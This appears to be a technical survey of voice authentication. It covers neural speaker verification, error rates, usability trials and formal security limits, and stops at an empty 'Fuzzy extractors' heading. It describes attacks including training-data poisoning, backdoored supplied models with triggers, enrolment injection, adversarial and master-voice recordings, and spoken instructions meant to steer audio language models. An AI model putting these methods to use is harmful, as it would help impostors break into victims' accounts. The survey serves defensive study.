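# Security of Voice Authentication against Attacks on Neural Speaker Verification

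## How voice authentication works and where an attacker can reach it

Voice authentication confirms who a person is from the sound of their speech. When a customer rings a bank, for example, software compares a few spoken words with a sample the account holder supplied earlier. The method is a form of biometrics, which recognises people by bodily or behavioural traits rather than by something they know, such as a password, or carry, such as a bank card. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including phone unlocking, voice assistants, banking, smart homes and access control in courts and police work.

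Voice authentication relies on speaker verification, which decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Speaker identification instead picks one speaker out of many, and speech recognition turns speech into text. The first verification systems, in the mid-twentieth century, used hand-designed acoustic measurements and statistical models. Over the past decade, neural networks have taken over the task of comparing voices and made it far more accurate. They have also given attackers new methods, because a network's decisions depend on its training data and can be affected by changes in a recording that a listener would not notice.

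### One login, from microphone to decision

At a common rate of 16,000 measurements per second, three seconds of a customer's speech become 48,000 numbers. These numbers trace air pressure over time and are a poor basis for comparing voices directly, so software cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes the energy of each slice in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is a grid of about 300 slices by 80 bands. These settings are close to a convention. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting altered audio, and *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026), which presents a compact verification network, both use them.

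A neural network converts this grid into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers whose length stays the same however long the customer spoke. The list has 192 entries in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) and 256 in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025). Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of one speaker's recordings lie close together and those of different speakers lie further apart.

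For each account the service holds a voice template, the stored reference for that user. It compares the new embedding *e* with the template *t* by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{e \cdot t}{\|e\|\,\|t\|}$$

The formula treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, a template of (3, 4) and a login of (4, 3) would score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a near match, while a login of (−4, 3) would score 0. The service accepts the login if the score is at or above a threshold it chose beforehand. The raw score measures only closeness, so 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the speaker is genuine.

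A service may also run a spoofing detector, a separate model that classifies speech as either live human speech or speech that was replayed, synthesized or converted from another voice. The speaker verification model checks whether the voice matches the claimed speaker's, so it can accept a good imitation that the spoofing detector rejects.

### The networks behind the embedding

Before neural networks, the standard reference was the i-vector, a statistical summary of a recording, typically in 400 to 600 numbers. *Deep neural networks for small footprint text-dependent speaker verification* (Variani, Lei and colleagues, 2014) replaced it with the d-vector, which averages the features in the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify speakers from slices of a recording. *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that maps a whole recording of any length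 to a fixed-length embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, from 2020, adds learned weights that favour the more informative features and combines patterns from several time scales. It is still a common baseline.

The most accurate recent systems build on self-supervised models, which first learn from unlabelled speech, often by predicting masked stretches of it. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) names wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM as milestones. Developers then adapt such a model using recordings labelled by speaker. Li and colleagues adapted w2v-BERT 2.0, which has about 600 million parameters and was pre-trained on 4.5 million hours of audio in 143 languages.

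### Training, enrolment and login

The developer trains the network once, before the service has any customers, using recordings of other people. A common training collection, VoxCeleb2, holds more than a million recordings of 5,994 speakers. During training, the network has an extra final layer with one output per training speaker, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights until it assigns each recording to the right person. Most developers add a margin, which requires the right speaker to score clearly higher than all the others. This pulls each speaker's recordings together and pushes different speakers apart. The developer then discards the final layer, which only identifies the training speakers. The remaining network can place the voices of people who were not in the training data.

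To enrol, a new user supplies a few recordings. The trained network turns each one into an embedding, and the service usually stores the average of these embeddings as the user's voice template. Enrolment doesn't change the network's weights, so a bank with a million enrolled customers runs one network and stores a million templates, each a short list of numbers. At login, the same network produces a new embedding, and the service compares it with one template. Some services also adjust the template after each successful login to keep up with changes in the voice as it ages.

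An attacker who corrupts the training changes the network that serves every customer, and the effect lasts until the developer replaces that network. Corrupting an enrolment changes only one template, and enrolling the customer again can undo the damage.

Services also differ in what the user has to say. A fixed-phrase (text-dependent) system uses the same words at enrolment and at login. Because the expected sounds are set in advance, it can work with very little speech. However, an attacker needs a recording of only that phrase, although a service can counter this by prompting for random words. A free-speech (text-independent) system accepts any words, so it can check a caller's voice during an ordinary conversation. The user has nothing to remember or repeat, but the system must separate the voice from the words. Kamel and colleagues describe deployments that combine the two, with background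 checks for routine calls and a spoken challenge before a high-value transaction.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A verification system can fail in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by other speakers that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of attempts by the rightful user that it wrongly refuses. Suppose that a test of one system yields these invented scores, ten for each kind of attempt:

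| Who is speaking | Scores |
|---|---|
| The rightful user | 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.63, 0.59, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41 |
| Other people | 0.56, 0.52, 0.43, 0.37, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.16, 0.11, 0.04 |

The two rows overlap between 0.41 and 0.56, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The service can only choose which mistakes to make:

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
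| 0.40 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

At a threshold of 0.50, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 20%, so the equal error rate is 20%. Researchers like this measure because it summarizes a system in one number, but the threshold that produces it is not a recommended setting. A bank that fears fraud will raise the threshold and wrongly reject more of its own customers.

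A stricter threshold rejects more genuine speakers. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a baseline, a medium-sized network trained by a standard method on the 5,994 speakers of VoxCeleb2. When the threshold let through one impostor attempt in a thousand, the network accepted 86.6% of genuine attempts. When the threshold was tightened to one in ten thousand, it accepted 72.1% and so rejected more than a quarter. The test was hard because every pair of recordings came from people of the same gender and nationality.

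Such figures are usually measured on VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the equal error rate on its original list of test pairs fell from 8.8% with i-vectors to 0.8% with ECAPA-TDNN. Li and colleagues reduced it to 0.12%, or about one error in 800 attempts, whether genuine or impostor. Their rates were 0.27% on the extended list and 0.55% on the hard list, which pairs speakers of the same gender and nationality. This level of accuracy no longer requires an enormous model. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov reached 0.29%, 0.52% and 0.99% on the three lists with about 12 million parameters.

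These rates hold for English-language media clips of reasonable length and rise steeply for other kinds of speech and for shorter clips. *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling* (Li, Xiao and Lee, 2026) reports equal error rates for an ECAPA-TDNN of 1.07% on the original VoxCeleb1 list and 15.3% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese celebrities' speech. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 18 publicly available networks under 11 groups of conditions. The best of them, a w2v-BERT 2.0 system, averaged 9.96%. Accents and dialects were among the hardest conditions, with equal error rates of around 20 to 22% even for the leading networks. On VoxCeleb clips cut to half a second, the average over all 18 networks was 31.2%, compared with 4.7% at three seconds.

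Any one bank's result could differ from the 9.96% average, which gives far-field recordings and people talking over one another the same weight as a change of microphone. A service can also tune its system to its own callers, which Shangguan and colleagues deliberately did not do. But the results vary enough that a buyer can learn little about performance on a phone line from a VoxCeleb figure alone.

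The "other people" in all these tests are strangers who were not trying to get in. The researchers paired their ordinary speech with someone else's template. An equal error rate of 0.12% therefore measures how often voices match by accident, not how well the system resists someone who has prepared a recording to fool it.

### What an attacker may know

The difficulty of such preparation depends first on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete network, including its weights, and can compute how each small change to a recording would move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and observe the system's response. An attacker who receives a numerical score can tell whether the last change helped, while one who receives only an acceptance or refusal gets almost no guidance. Kamel and colleagues call the attacker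 who sees scores "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for the one who sees only the decision, but other authors use "black-box" for both, so two black-box results may not describe equally difficult attacks.

Keeping a service's model secret gives limited protection, because several of the networks described above are free to download. An attacker can use full knowledge of one of these to craft audio that fools it, then try the same audio on the real service, expecting networks with similar training to share weaknesses.

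### Six points of attack

The pipeline offers an attacker six places to act, and the requirements differ sharply:

| Point of attack | Access | Knowledge of the model | Sample of the victim's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A source from which the developer collects recordings | Useful, not always necessary | Only to aim at a particular person |
| Supplied model | The model file, or the company that makes it | Usually full | Not necessarily |
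| Enrolment | The victim's enrolment session or the recordings from it | None in the simplest case | No; the attacker's own voice serves |
| Login audio | The phone line, app or microphone open to any user | None for replayed or cloned speech; white-box or black-box for altered audio | Yes for replay and cloning; usually for altered audio |
| Spoofing detector | The same as for login audio | White-box or black-box, now for two models | Usually |
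| Fallback route | The service's recovery page or call centre | None | No; personal details or a stolen code instead |

An attacker can corrupt the data from which a model learns, which is called data poisoning. This is possible because developers need so much speech that they use collections such as VoxCeleb, which is drawn from videos on the open web. These collections can contain a million clips, and few developers check them all. The attacker must act long before the first login and has little control over which developer uses the corrupted data.

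A service can license or download a network instead of training its own. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder at an honest one, could then deliver a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a recording contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Tests on normal speech may well miss the backdoor, because the model can perform as advertised when the trigger is absent.

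Enrolment is vulnerable because the service has no template yet and must establish the new user's identity by some other means. An attacker who gets past that check, or who can add files to the batch, can add their own recordings to the victim's enrolment. This attack, called enrolment injection, shifts the template towards the attacker's voice without changing the network.

Login audio is the most exposed point because the service has to accept sound from people it has not yet identified. An attacker can replay a recording of the victim, generate new speech in the victim's voice (voice cloning), or submit an adversarial example, which is a recording with small deliberate changes that make the network give the answer the attacker wants. Audio that enters digitally, through a file upload or an internet call, keeps most of the attacker's fine adjustments, although compression may blur them.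 In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the audio to a microphone, and the room, the background noise and both devices distort it.

Kamel and colleagues describe a newer variant in which some experimental systems use a language model with audio input to judge whether two recordings share a speaker. The model processes the words as well as the voice, so an attacker might try to steer it with spoken instructions in the login audio.

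The spoofing detector is usually a neural network too, with the same kinds of weakness as the speaker verification network it protects. It still makes the attacker's task harder, because one recording must both match the victim's voice and pass as live human speech.

The fallback route bypasses the voice check. Genuine callers can fail the check because they have a cold or are calling from a noisy street, and a strict threshold rejects some healthy callers too. The strict setting of Koutsianos and colleagues would reject more than a quarter of genuine callers. A service that rejected that many would have to offer them another way in, such as a PIN, a code by text message, security questions or a human agent. An impostor can fail the voice check on purpose and take the same route. Raising the threshold also sends more genuine customers there, which makes an impostor less conspicuous to the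 staff.

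## User studies: is speaking easier than remembering a password?

The main argument for voice authentication is convenience. A customer who logs in by speaking doesn't have to invent or remember a password, and can log in while driving or cooking. The service needs no special hardware, because every phone has a microphone. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, add that an adult's voice stays fairly stable, whereas a beard or new make-up can change a face, and that microphones cost less than high-resolution cameras. *Voice Biometrics for User Authentication*, which describes a trial at IBM, argues that passwords are tolerable on a laptop but too awkward to type on a phone's small keyboard.

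Passwords are a burden. *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of thousands of web users who had, on average, 25 accounts each and only six different passwords. Security papers that call voice more convenient, though, seldom test the claim. Li, Baird and Lin assert it in their introduction, but their experiments deal only with attacks and defences.

### Trials with a stopwatch

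*Biometric Authentication on a Mobile Device* (Trewin, Swart and colleagues, 2012) compared logging in by voice, face, gesture and typed password in a laboratory study. Participants also did a memory task, to measure how much each method disrupted other work. Voice and face were both faster than typing a password. Speaking a PIN was the quickest way to give a biometric sample, but participants' short-term recall was better when they logged in by face. One plausible reason is that people hold a number in mind by silently repeating it, which is hard to do while saying something else. Participants did not consider any of the methods very usable. They strongly disliked giving two biometric samples at once, although this took less time than giving them separately.

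The speed result supports the advocates, but a user who speaks a PIN still has to remember the digits unless the screen displays them.

In *Voice and face interaction evaluation of a mobile authentication platform*, Miguel-Hurtado, Guest and Lunerti (2017) timed 48 people aged 18 to 45, in Britain and Norway, as they used an iPhone app in three sessions in different weeks. To enrol their voice, each person repeated a random five-digit sequence six times, which took 106 seconds on average. Enrolling a face took 72 seconds. The app also required a strong password, which took 120 seconds to choose, so voice enrolment was no slower than creating a password.

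Logging in went less well. A complete login, with both a voice and a face sample, took 48 seconds in the first session, and the longest part was waiting for the server. The app correctly processed 95% of face samples but only 89% of voice samples. It turned away another 8% of voice samples even though the user had spoken properly, mostly because it required users to start speaking at a precise moment. On the first login, 13% of voice samples were incorrect, compared with none of the face samples. Participants rated face login above 4 out of 5 and voice login between 3 and 4. Better instructions and a looser timing rule could prevent many of these failures. But they occurred before the system compared any voice with a template, so in a live service they would add to the false rejections.

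Banks have run much larger trials and published less about them. Before the Dutch bank ABN AMRO introduced voice verification in 2006, more than 1,450 people made 25,000 test calls, from landlines and mobiles and at all times of day. The testers included six twins, and the bank paid special attention to people with colds. The announcement, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Voice Authentication in Telephone Banking* (2006), gives no error rates or call times. Daily Times' *How our voices could unlock the connected world* reports that voice could cut Citi's call-centre identity check to 15 seconds on average. This was a claim about a service the bank had only begun to roll out, and it compares voice with the usual call-centre check rather than with typing a password.

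### What people say they prefer

*Usability Evaluation of Dialogue Designs for Voiceprint Authentication in Automated Telephone Banking* describes an experiment in which 120 telephone-banking customers compared three designs. The simplest checked the caller's voice as they spoke their account number and sort code. The second also asked for a random string of digits, and the third for a secret known only to the caller. Participants rated the version with the secret highest for both security and overall quality, even though it still required them to remember something. A majority wanted voiceprints to supplement existing security rather than replace it.

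A survey by SpeechStorm, a voice biometrics company, shows the same pattern, although its headline figure is more favourable. According to techpartner.news, 86% of respondents would be happier with voice biometrics in some form, made up of 28% who wanted voice alone and 58% who wanted it combined with a PIN or password. Two-thirds of the supporters would therefore still have had something to remember.

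In *User perceptions of security and usability of single-factor and two-factor authentication*, Gunson, Marshall and colleagues (2011) asked 62 customers of a British bank to log in by phone with a secret number alone, and then with a secret number plus a code from a hardware token. The customers thought the token was more secure but rated it lower for convenience and ease of use, and calls with it took longer.

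*Multimodal User Authentication in Smart Environments* (Aloba, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 117 paid online workers and 43 computer science students about logging in at home and elsewhere. Respondents rated newer methods, including voice, significantly below familiar ones such as passwords and fingerprint scanners because they doubted the newer methods' accuracy or security. They also found the newer methods awkward to use in front of others and were reluctant to do so except among people they trusted. Some participants in the trial by Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues also disliked saying digits aloud near other people.

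Aloba and colleagues' respondents rated methods from memory or imagination, since nobody logged in as part of the survey. Such answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. In a survey by the identity-checking firm Digidentity, reported in SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security*, 62% of participants said they would tolerate at most two additional minutes of security checks. Yet Sasse and colleagues cite research in which users refused to spend even one minute logging in to a system they needed for only a couple of minutes. Mecke, Saad and colleagues (2024) warn in *Do They Understand What They Are Using?* that what their 104 survey participants, mostly students, said about security might differ from what they do.

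### Eight criteria for usability

Bonneau and colleagues took a different approach and had experts rate 35 ways of logging in against the same list of benefits. Eight of the benefits concern usability. A method could offer a benefit fully, almost or not at all:

| Benefit to the user | Typed password | Voice | Password manager in Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to remember | No | Yes | Almost |
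| No added burden with hundreds of accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing to carry | Yes | Yes | Almost |
| No physical effort | No | Almost | Almost |
| Easy to learn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quick to use | Yes | Almost | Yes |
| Seldom fails for the rightful user | Almost | No | Yes |
| Easy to recover after a loss | Yes | No | No |

Passwords lose marks because people must remember and type them, and sometimes mistype them. They gain marks because everyone knows how they work, most are short, and users can easily reset forgotten ones. Voice is rated nearly the opposite way. The raters counted speaking as a slight effort and expected background noise and other practical problems to cause frequent failures, which also make the method slower. Voice gets no credit for recovery because a user who can no longer supply a matching voice needs another way in, and nobody can issue a new voice after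 a leak.

These ratings are judgements that Bonneau and colleagues made in 2012 about logging in to websites, mainly from computers. The focus on computers may explain why they rate passwords as quick, while Trewin and colleagues found them slower than voice on a mobile device. Neural networks have since made voice comparison much more accurate, which weakens the case for the "no" on failures, but they have not made recovery easier. The "yes" for hundreds of accounts refers only to mental load. If 25 services each required an enrolment as long as the one Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues timed, a user would spend 44 minutes repeating digits.

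Bonneau and colleagues warn against simply counting the benefits, because how much each one matters depends on how the scheme is used. For example, the ability to handle hundreds of accounts is very important in a universal replacement for passwords but matters little to a bank protecting one account.

### The cost of being refused

Speed comparisons usually assume that the login works. A fair comparison also has to include the times when the service refuses a genuine user, who tries again and then falls back on a password. Let *v* be the time for one spoken attempt and *p* the time to type the password. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the service refuses the first attempt, and *r*₂ the chance that it refuses the second after refusing the first. The expected login time is then

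$$T = v + r_1 v + r_1 r_2 p$$

Every user spends time *v* speaking on the first attempt, a share *r*₁ are refused and speak again, and a share *r*₁*r*₂ are refused twice and must also type the password. Suppose speaking takes 6 seconds and typing takes 10 (both invented figures). Realistic values for *r*₁ are 13.4% and 27.9%, the refusal rates of Koutsianos and colleagues' baseline network at its looser and stricter thresholds.

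The value of *r*₂ depends on why the first attempt failed. If the cause was a passing cough, the second attempt has the same chance as the first. If the caller has a cold or is standing beside a busy road, the second attempt will probably fail too. The table uses 80% for that case:

| First attempt refused | Second attempt refused | Expected time | Users who end up typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 13.4% | 7.0 seconds | 1.8% |
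| 13.4% | 80% | 7.9 seconds | 10.7% |
| 27.9% | 27.9% | 8.5 seconds | 7.8% |
| 27.9% | 80% | 9.9 seconds | 22.3% |

Voice is faster than the 10-second password in every row, but only barely in the last. The average also hides how much the delay varies between callers. A caller with a heavy cold, who has an 80% chance of being rejected on each attempt, would need 17.2 seconds on average and would have to type the password in 64% of logins.

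The example favours voice by assuming that people who fall back on the password still know it. Someone who needs a password only a few times a year is more likely to have forgotten it, and a reset can take minutes. Customers of a service with a password fallback still have to remember a password, and they get little practice at it.

### Voices and places the trials leave out

Mecke and colleagues cite earlier research that found voice unsuitable for crowded places and a survey whose respondents worried about surrounding noise. Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues played background noise in some of their tests, but only at 50 decibels, which is as loud as a large office and much quieter than a busy street.

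A network can also fail on speech that people still understand. In *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness*, Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) tested six networks whose equal error rates on ordinary recordings ranged from 1.1% to 5.5%. They then distorted the recordings by keeping only whether each measurement was positive or negative. Listeners can still understand much of this speech, but the networks' equal error rates rose to between 9.5% and 39.3%. The distortion is far harsher than an ordinary phone line's, but the software may still fail to recognise a caller whom a human agent can understand.

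There is less evidence on illness, ageing and speech impairment. ABN AMRO tested people with colds but did not report their results in its announcement. Li, Baird and Lin describe the adult voice as stable, but some services need to update templates as voices age, and the trial by Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues included no one over 45. That trial also has no separate results for people with speech impairments. A strict timing rule like the one in its app would be especially hard for someone who stammers.

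Speaking can help people who are blind or cannot easily use a keyboard. Bonneau and colleagues list accessibility separately from usability and rate voice as almost accessible, because biometric systems commonly fail to register some people. They rate passwords as fully accessible by definition, since a scheme only has to be usable by people who can already use passwords.

Accent may matter as much as disability. Even the leading networks handled accents and dialects poorly in the comparison by Shangguan and colleagues, so a service that sets one threshold for everyone could be quick for most customers but regularly refuse a minority. The trial by Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues could not have measured such a difference, because its 48 participants came originally from 19 countries, with too few speakers from each.

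A study with a small sample can miss some problems. If a difficulty affects one customer in 50, the chance that a random group of 48 people includes nobody with it is 0.98⁴⁸, or about 38%. At a bank with a million customers, 20,000 people would have that difficulty.

### Password managers and passkeys

The case for voice depends on the alternative being a memorised password, but many people now use a password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in, so they remember at most one. In the table of eight benefits, Firefox's manager does at least as well as voice, except that the user has to remember a master password and carry a device. If a manager fills in a password in two seconds, the six-second voice login in the worked example is slower even if the service never refuses anyone.

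A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer. The owner approves its use by unlocking the device, usually with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Passkeys build on a standard called FIDO2. *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* applies the full framework of Bonneau and colleagues and concludes that no other existing alternative to passwords offers as many benefits. It also reports a study with 94 participants, conducted because it was unclear whether people would accept a login that depends on something they have instead of something they know.

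That dependence on a device leaves voice with one clear advantage. Bonneau and colleagues found that only biometric methods free users from having to remember or carry anything. A customer whose phone has been stolen can call the bank from a borrowed one and still be verified by voice. Passkey providers reduce the problem by copying passkeys between devices through an online account, but a user who loses every device must first get back into that account.

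Voice login helps most on an ordinary phone call, where a password manager cannot fill anything in. Gunson and colleagues note that callers must respond under time pressure, with nothing on a screen to jog their memory. The British telephone-banking service on which they based their experiment handled 5.5 million calls a month in 2011. Today a bank could ask many of its callers to confirm the call in its app, using the phone's fingerprint or face check. Voice login saves those callers little effort, but callers on a landline or without a smartphone can still benefit.

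## Security theory: what can be proved about a password and not about a voice

A caller without a smartphone often has to choose between a voice login and a remembered number, such as a PIN. The number can come with a mathematical proof of how rarely an attacker will guess it, but no voice system offers such a proof. The proof, called a formal guarantee, defines what the attacker knows and can do and what counts as success, then derives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. The limit holds for every attacker who fits the definition, including one whose method nobody has thought of yet.

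### Guessing a six-digit code

Suppose a bank's computer picks a six-digit code at random, and the phone line locks after three wrong entries. The attacker knows these rules but nothing about the code, and succeeds by entering it correctly. All 1,000,000 codes are equally likely, so the first guess is right with probability 1 in 1,000,000. The second guess succeeds only if the first was wrong and the second is right:

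$$\frac{999{,}999}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{999{,}999} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Each of the three guesses adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the attacker's chance of getting in, for a total of 3 in 1,000,000. Neither ingenuity nor a faster computer can improve these odds, because every code is equally likely. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who watches the customer type the code or tricks the customer into revealing it, because the definition excludes such attackers.

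The guarantee also disappears when customers choose their own codes. *Computational Fuzzy Extractors* (Fuller, Meng and Reyzin, 2013) includes a table of four-digit iPhone codes in which 1234 made up 10.7%, 1111 6.0% and 0000 1.9%. Trying those three codes would therefore open 18.6% of phones, compared with 0.03% for any three codes if the codes were random.

Cryptographers measure this weakness with min-entropy. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on deriving cryptographic keys from biometrics, define it as

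$$H_\infty = -\log_2 p_{\max}$$

where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the single most likely value. Each extra bit halves the chance that the attacker's best guess is right. A random six-digit code has 19.9 bits of min-entropy and a random four-digit code has 13.3, but the iPhone codes have only 3.2. A bank can fix this by issuing random codes or by refusing popular ones. It has no such control over its customers' voices.

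### Why a false acceptance rate is not a guarantee

A false acceptance rate is an average over people who were not trying to get in, so it should not be read as the probability that an attacker guesses correctly, because an attacker can choose which voice to present. Suppose one voice in a hundred matches a tenth of all templates, and the other 99 match none. The average false acceptance rate is 0.1%, yet an attacker who finds the unusual voice gets into 10% of accounts. Real populations do vary in this way. Biometrics researchers call people who easily match others "wolves" and people whom others easily match "lambs" (Marras, Korus and colleagues, *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, 2022).

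An attacker who doesn't care which account opens can succeed with an ordinary voice. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, a typical voice tried once on each of a million accounts opens about 1,000 of them. A limit of three tries per account doesn't prevent this. If the accounts were protected by random six-digit codes instead, one guess on each would open one account on average. Guessing 1234 on each would open about 107,000 if the owners had chosen codes like those in the iPhone table. Voice can therefore be much harder to guess than a PIN the customer chose, though easier than one a computer picked at random.

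### How many trials a low error rate takes

A bank might hope to match the random code by buying a very accurate system and testing it. Suppose the true false acceptance rate is *p* and the testers make *N* independent trials. The chance that they see no false acceptance at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, they need a limit at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

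$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Testers who see no false acceptances in 3,000 trials can claim only a rate below about one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, they need about three million trials with no false acceptances.

Public tests are much smaller. The standard VoxCeleb1 test, as Marras and colleagues describe it, has 37,720 pairs of recordings from 40 speakers. If every pair came from two different people and a network accepted none of them, the limit would be about one in 12,600. Even that is too low, because 40 people form only 780 different pairs, so the test compares the same two voices many times. Counting each pair of people once gives a limit of about one in 260. Three million fully independent trials would need six million people, each taking part in only one comparison.

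Face recognition researchers already report results at lower false acceptance rates. Koutsianos and colleagues report face results at one false acceptance in 10,000 and one in 100,000, which they describe as standard settings for two face benchmarks. More data could let voice tests reach the same rates, but the results would still apply only to speakers and recordings like those in the test, and only to people who speak normally.

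### Voices are public and permanent

A customer can keep a password secret from everyone except the service, but not a voice, which anyone within earshot can hear. Tandogan and Sencar (2020), in *Estimating Uniqueness of I-Vector Based Representation of Human Voice*, note that many voice samples are available online and that a fraudster can collect more, very cheaply, with automated phone calls. Voice cloning software can use a short sample to produce sentences the victim never spoke. Voice authentication therefore cannot rely on the voice being secret, however accurate the system's network is.

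Theft of a voice also has more lasting effects than theft of a password, because a customer can change a leaked password in minutes but cannot get a new voice. A fixed-phrase service can change the phrase, which makes a stolen recording of the old phrase useless for replay, but the thief can still clone the voice.

Stored templates add to the risk. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) cite attacks that turned unprotected face embeddings back into pictures that passed the login check, with success rates above 90%. They point out that encrypting the embeddings doesn't help if a thief takes everything the server stores, because the server also has to store the key.

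### Are voices unique?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (August 2026) and rejected the claim, often made by advocates of voice authentication, that every voice is unique, like a fingerprint. They accept that voices carry information about who is speaking and that software can use it, but they dispute that each person has a fixed vocal pattern that nobody else shares.

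In 1962 Lawrence Kersta reported that people identified speakers correctly 99.65% of the time by looking at spectrograms, which show the energy in speech at each frequency over time. Researchers at Michigan State University then trained 29 examiners and ran 34,996 comparisons. In conditions meant to resemble police work, the examiners wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly attributed recordings of one speaker to different people about 13% of the time. In 1979 the US National Research Council urged great caution about using the method in court.

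The rest of the argument is that speech varies. Emotion, tiredness, illness and background noise change a voice within a day, and ageing changes it over decades. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and the late 1960s and early 1970s. Each speaker therefore covers a range of sounds, and the ranges of different speakers can overlap. Neural networks have the same difficulty because their embeddings also carry traces of the words spoken and the recording channel. Yang and colleagues conclude that a low error rate on a benchmark shows only that a network can separate the speakers in that benchmark under its conditions.

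The best reply comes from a paper published a year earlier. Singh and Raj (2025), in *Human Voice is Unique*, chose 44 measurable features of speech, such as pitch and speaking rate, and divided the range of each into *q* levels. This gives *q*<sup>44</sup> possible voices. They treated all of these as equally likely, distributed 10 billion people among them at random and calculated how often two people would land on the same one:

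| Levels per feature | Chance that a given person shares a voice with anyone | Chance that any two people share a voice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,760 | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 98 billion | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10<sup>34</sup> | 5 in 10<sup>25</sup> |

These numbers depend heavily on the features being statistically independent. Features can reflect different parts of how people produce speech, as Singh and Raj argue theirs do, without being independent in a population. Their list includes the first five resonant frequencies of the vocal tract and the average spacing between them, which can be calculated from the first and fifth. If the 44 features carried only as much information as 22 independent ones, three levels each would give about 31 billion possible voices. The chance that a given person shares a voice with someone would then rise from 1 in 98 billion to 27%.

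The calculation also gives each person a single fixed position, although a speaker with a cold may move to a different one. Singh and Raj acknowledge that their figures are neither upper nor lower bounds, and they call for separate work on twins and siblings. Their argument makes it plausible that no two people sound exactly alike. However, a verification system has to accept the rightful user's whole range of speech, and it may accept other people whose speech falls within that range. Even a unique voice would not be secret, just as a passport number is unique but available to anyone who has photocopied the passport.

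### Master voices

Marras and colleagues tried to make the most effective "wolf" they could. They called it a master voice, a single recording that matches many people the attacker has never heard. They started from an ordinary recording and repeatedly altered it to raise its average similarity to the voices of 1,000 speakers. Then they tested it on 1,000 different speakers, treating women and men separately. The system averaged ten recordings of each of these speakers into a template, and its threshold corresponded to a false acceptance rate of 1%.

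Before alteration, the recordings matched 2.4% of women and 0.4% of men on average. Afterwards they matched 69% of women and 38% of men. The researchers could not explain why women were so much more vulnerable. Their training data was 64% male, but they cite studies in which the balance of men and women had little effect on overall error rates.

The altered recordings worked poorly outside the system the researchers had made them for. In one test, recordings made for a network called VGGVox matched 90% of women on that network but only 3% to 6% on three others, hardly more than unaltered speech. Simulated playback through a loudspeaker and a room cut the success rate on VGGVox from 90% to 9%, although it recovered to 39% when the researchers included playback in the optimisation.

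A second method adjusted the voice produced by a cloning program, so the result sounded like a different speaker instead of speech with added noise. It was weaker but transferred better to other networks. The share of women matched rose from 3% to 27% on VGGVox and from 4–10% to 11–17% on the three other networks. The gains for men were smaller, and on one network the success rate fell.

These success rates may not carry over to a modern service. The networks had equal error rates of about 5% to 8% on full-length clips, compared with 0.12% for the best recent system on the same kind of test. A 1% false acceptance rate is also a lenient setting for a bank, and the researchers never played a master voice to a real device. A service could also compare each login with a set of unrelated templates and refuse a recording that matches many of them, as Marras and colleagues suggest. But the experiment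 does show that a system with an average false acceptance rate of 1% can accept one recording as a match for most of the women in a population.

Randomised smoothing can prove that sufficiently small changes to a recording won't alter a network's decision. The proof would not rule out a master voice made by cloning, because that is a new recording rather than a slightly altered one.

### Fuzzy extractors

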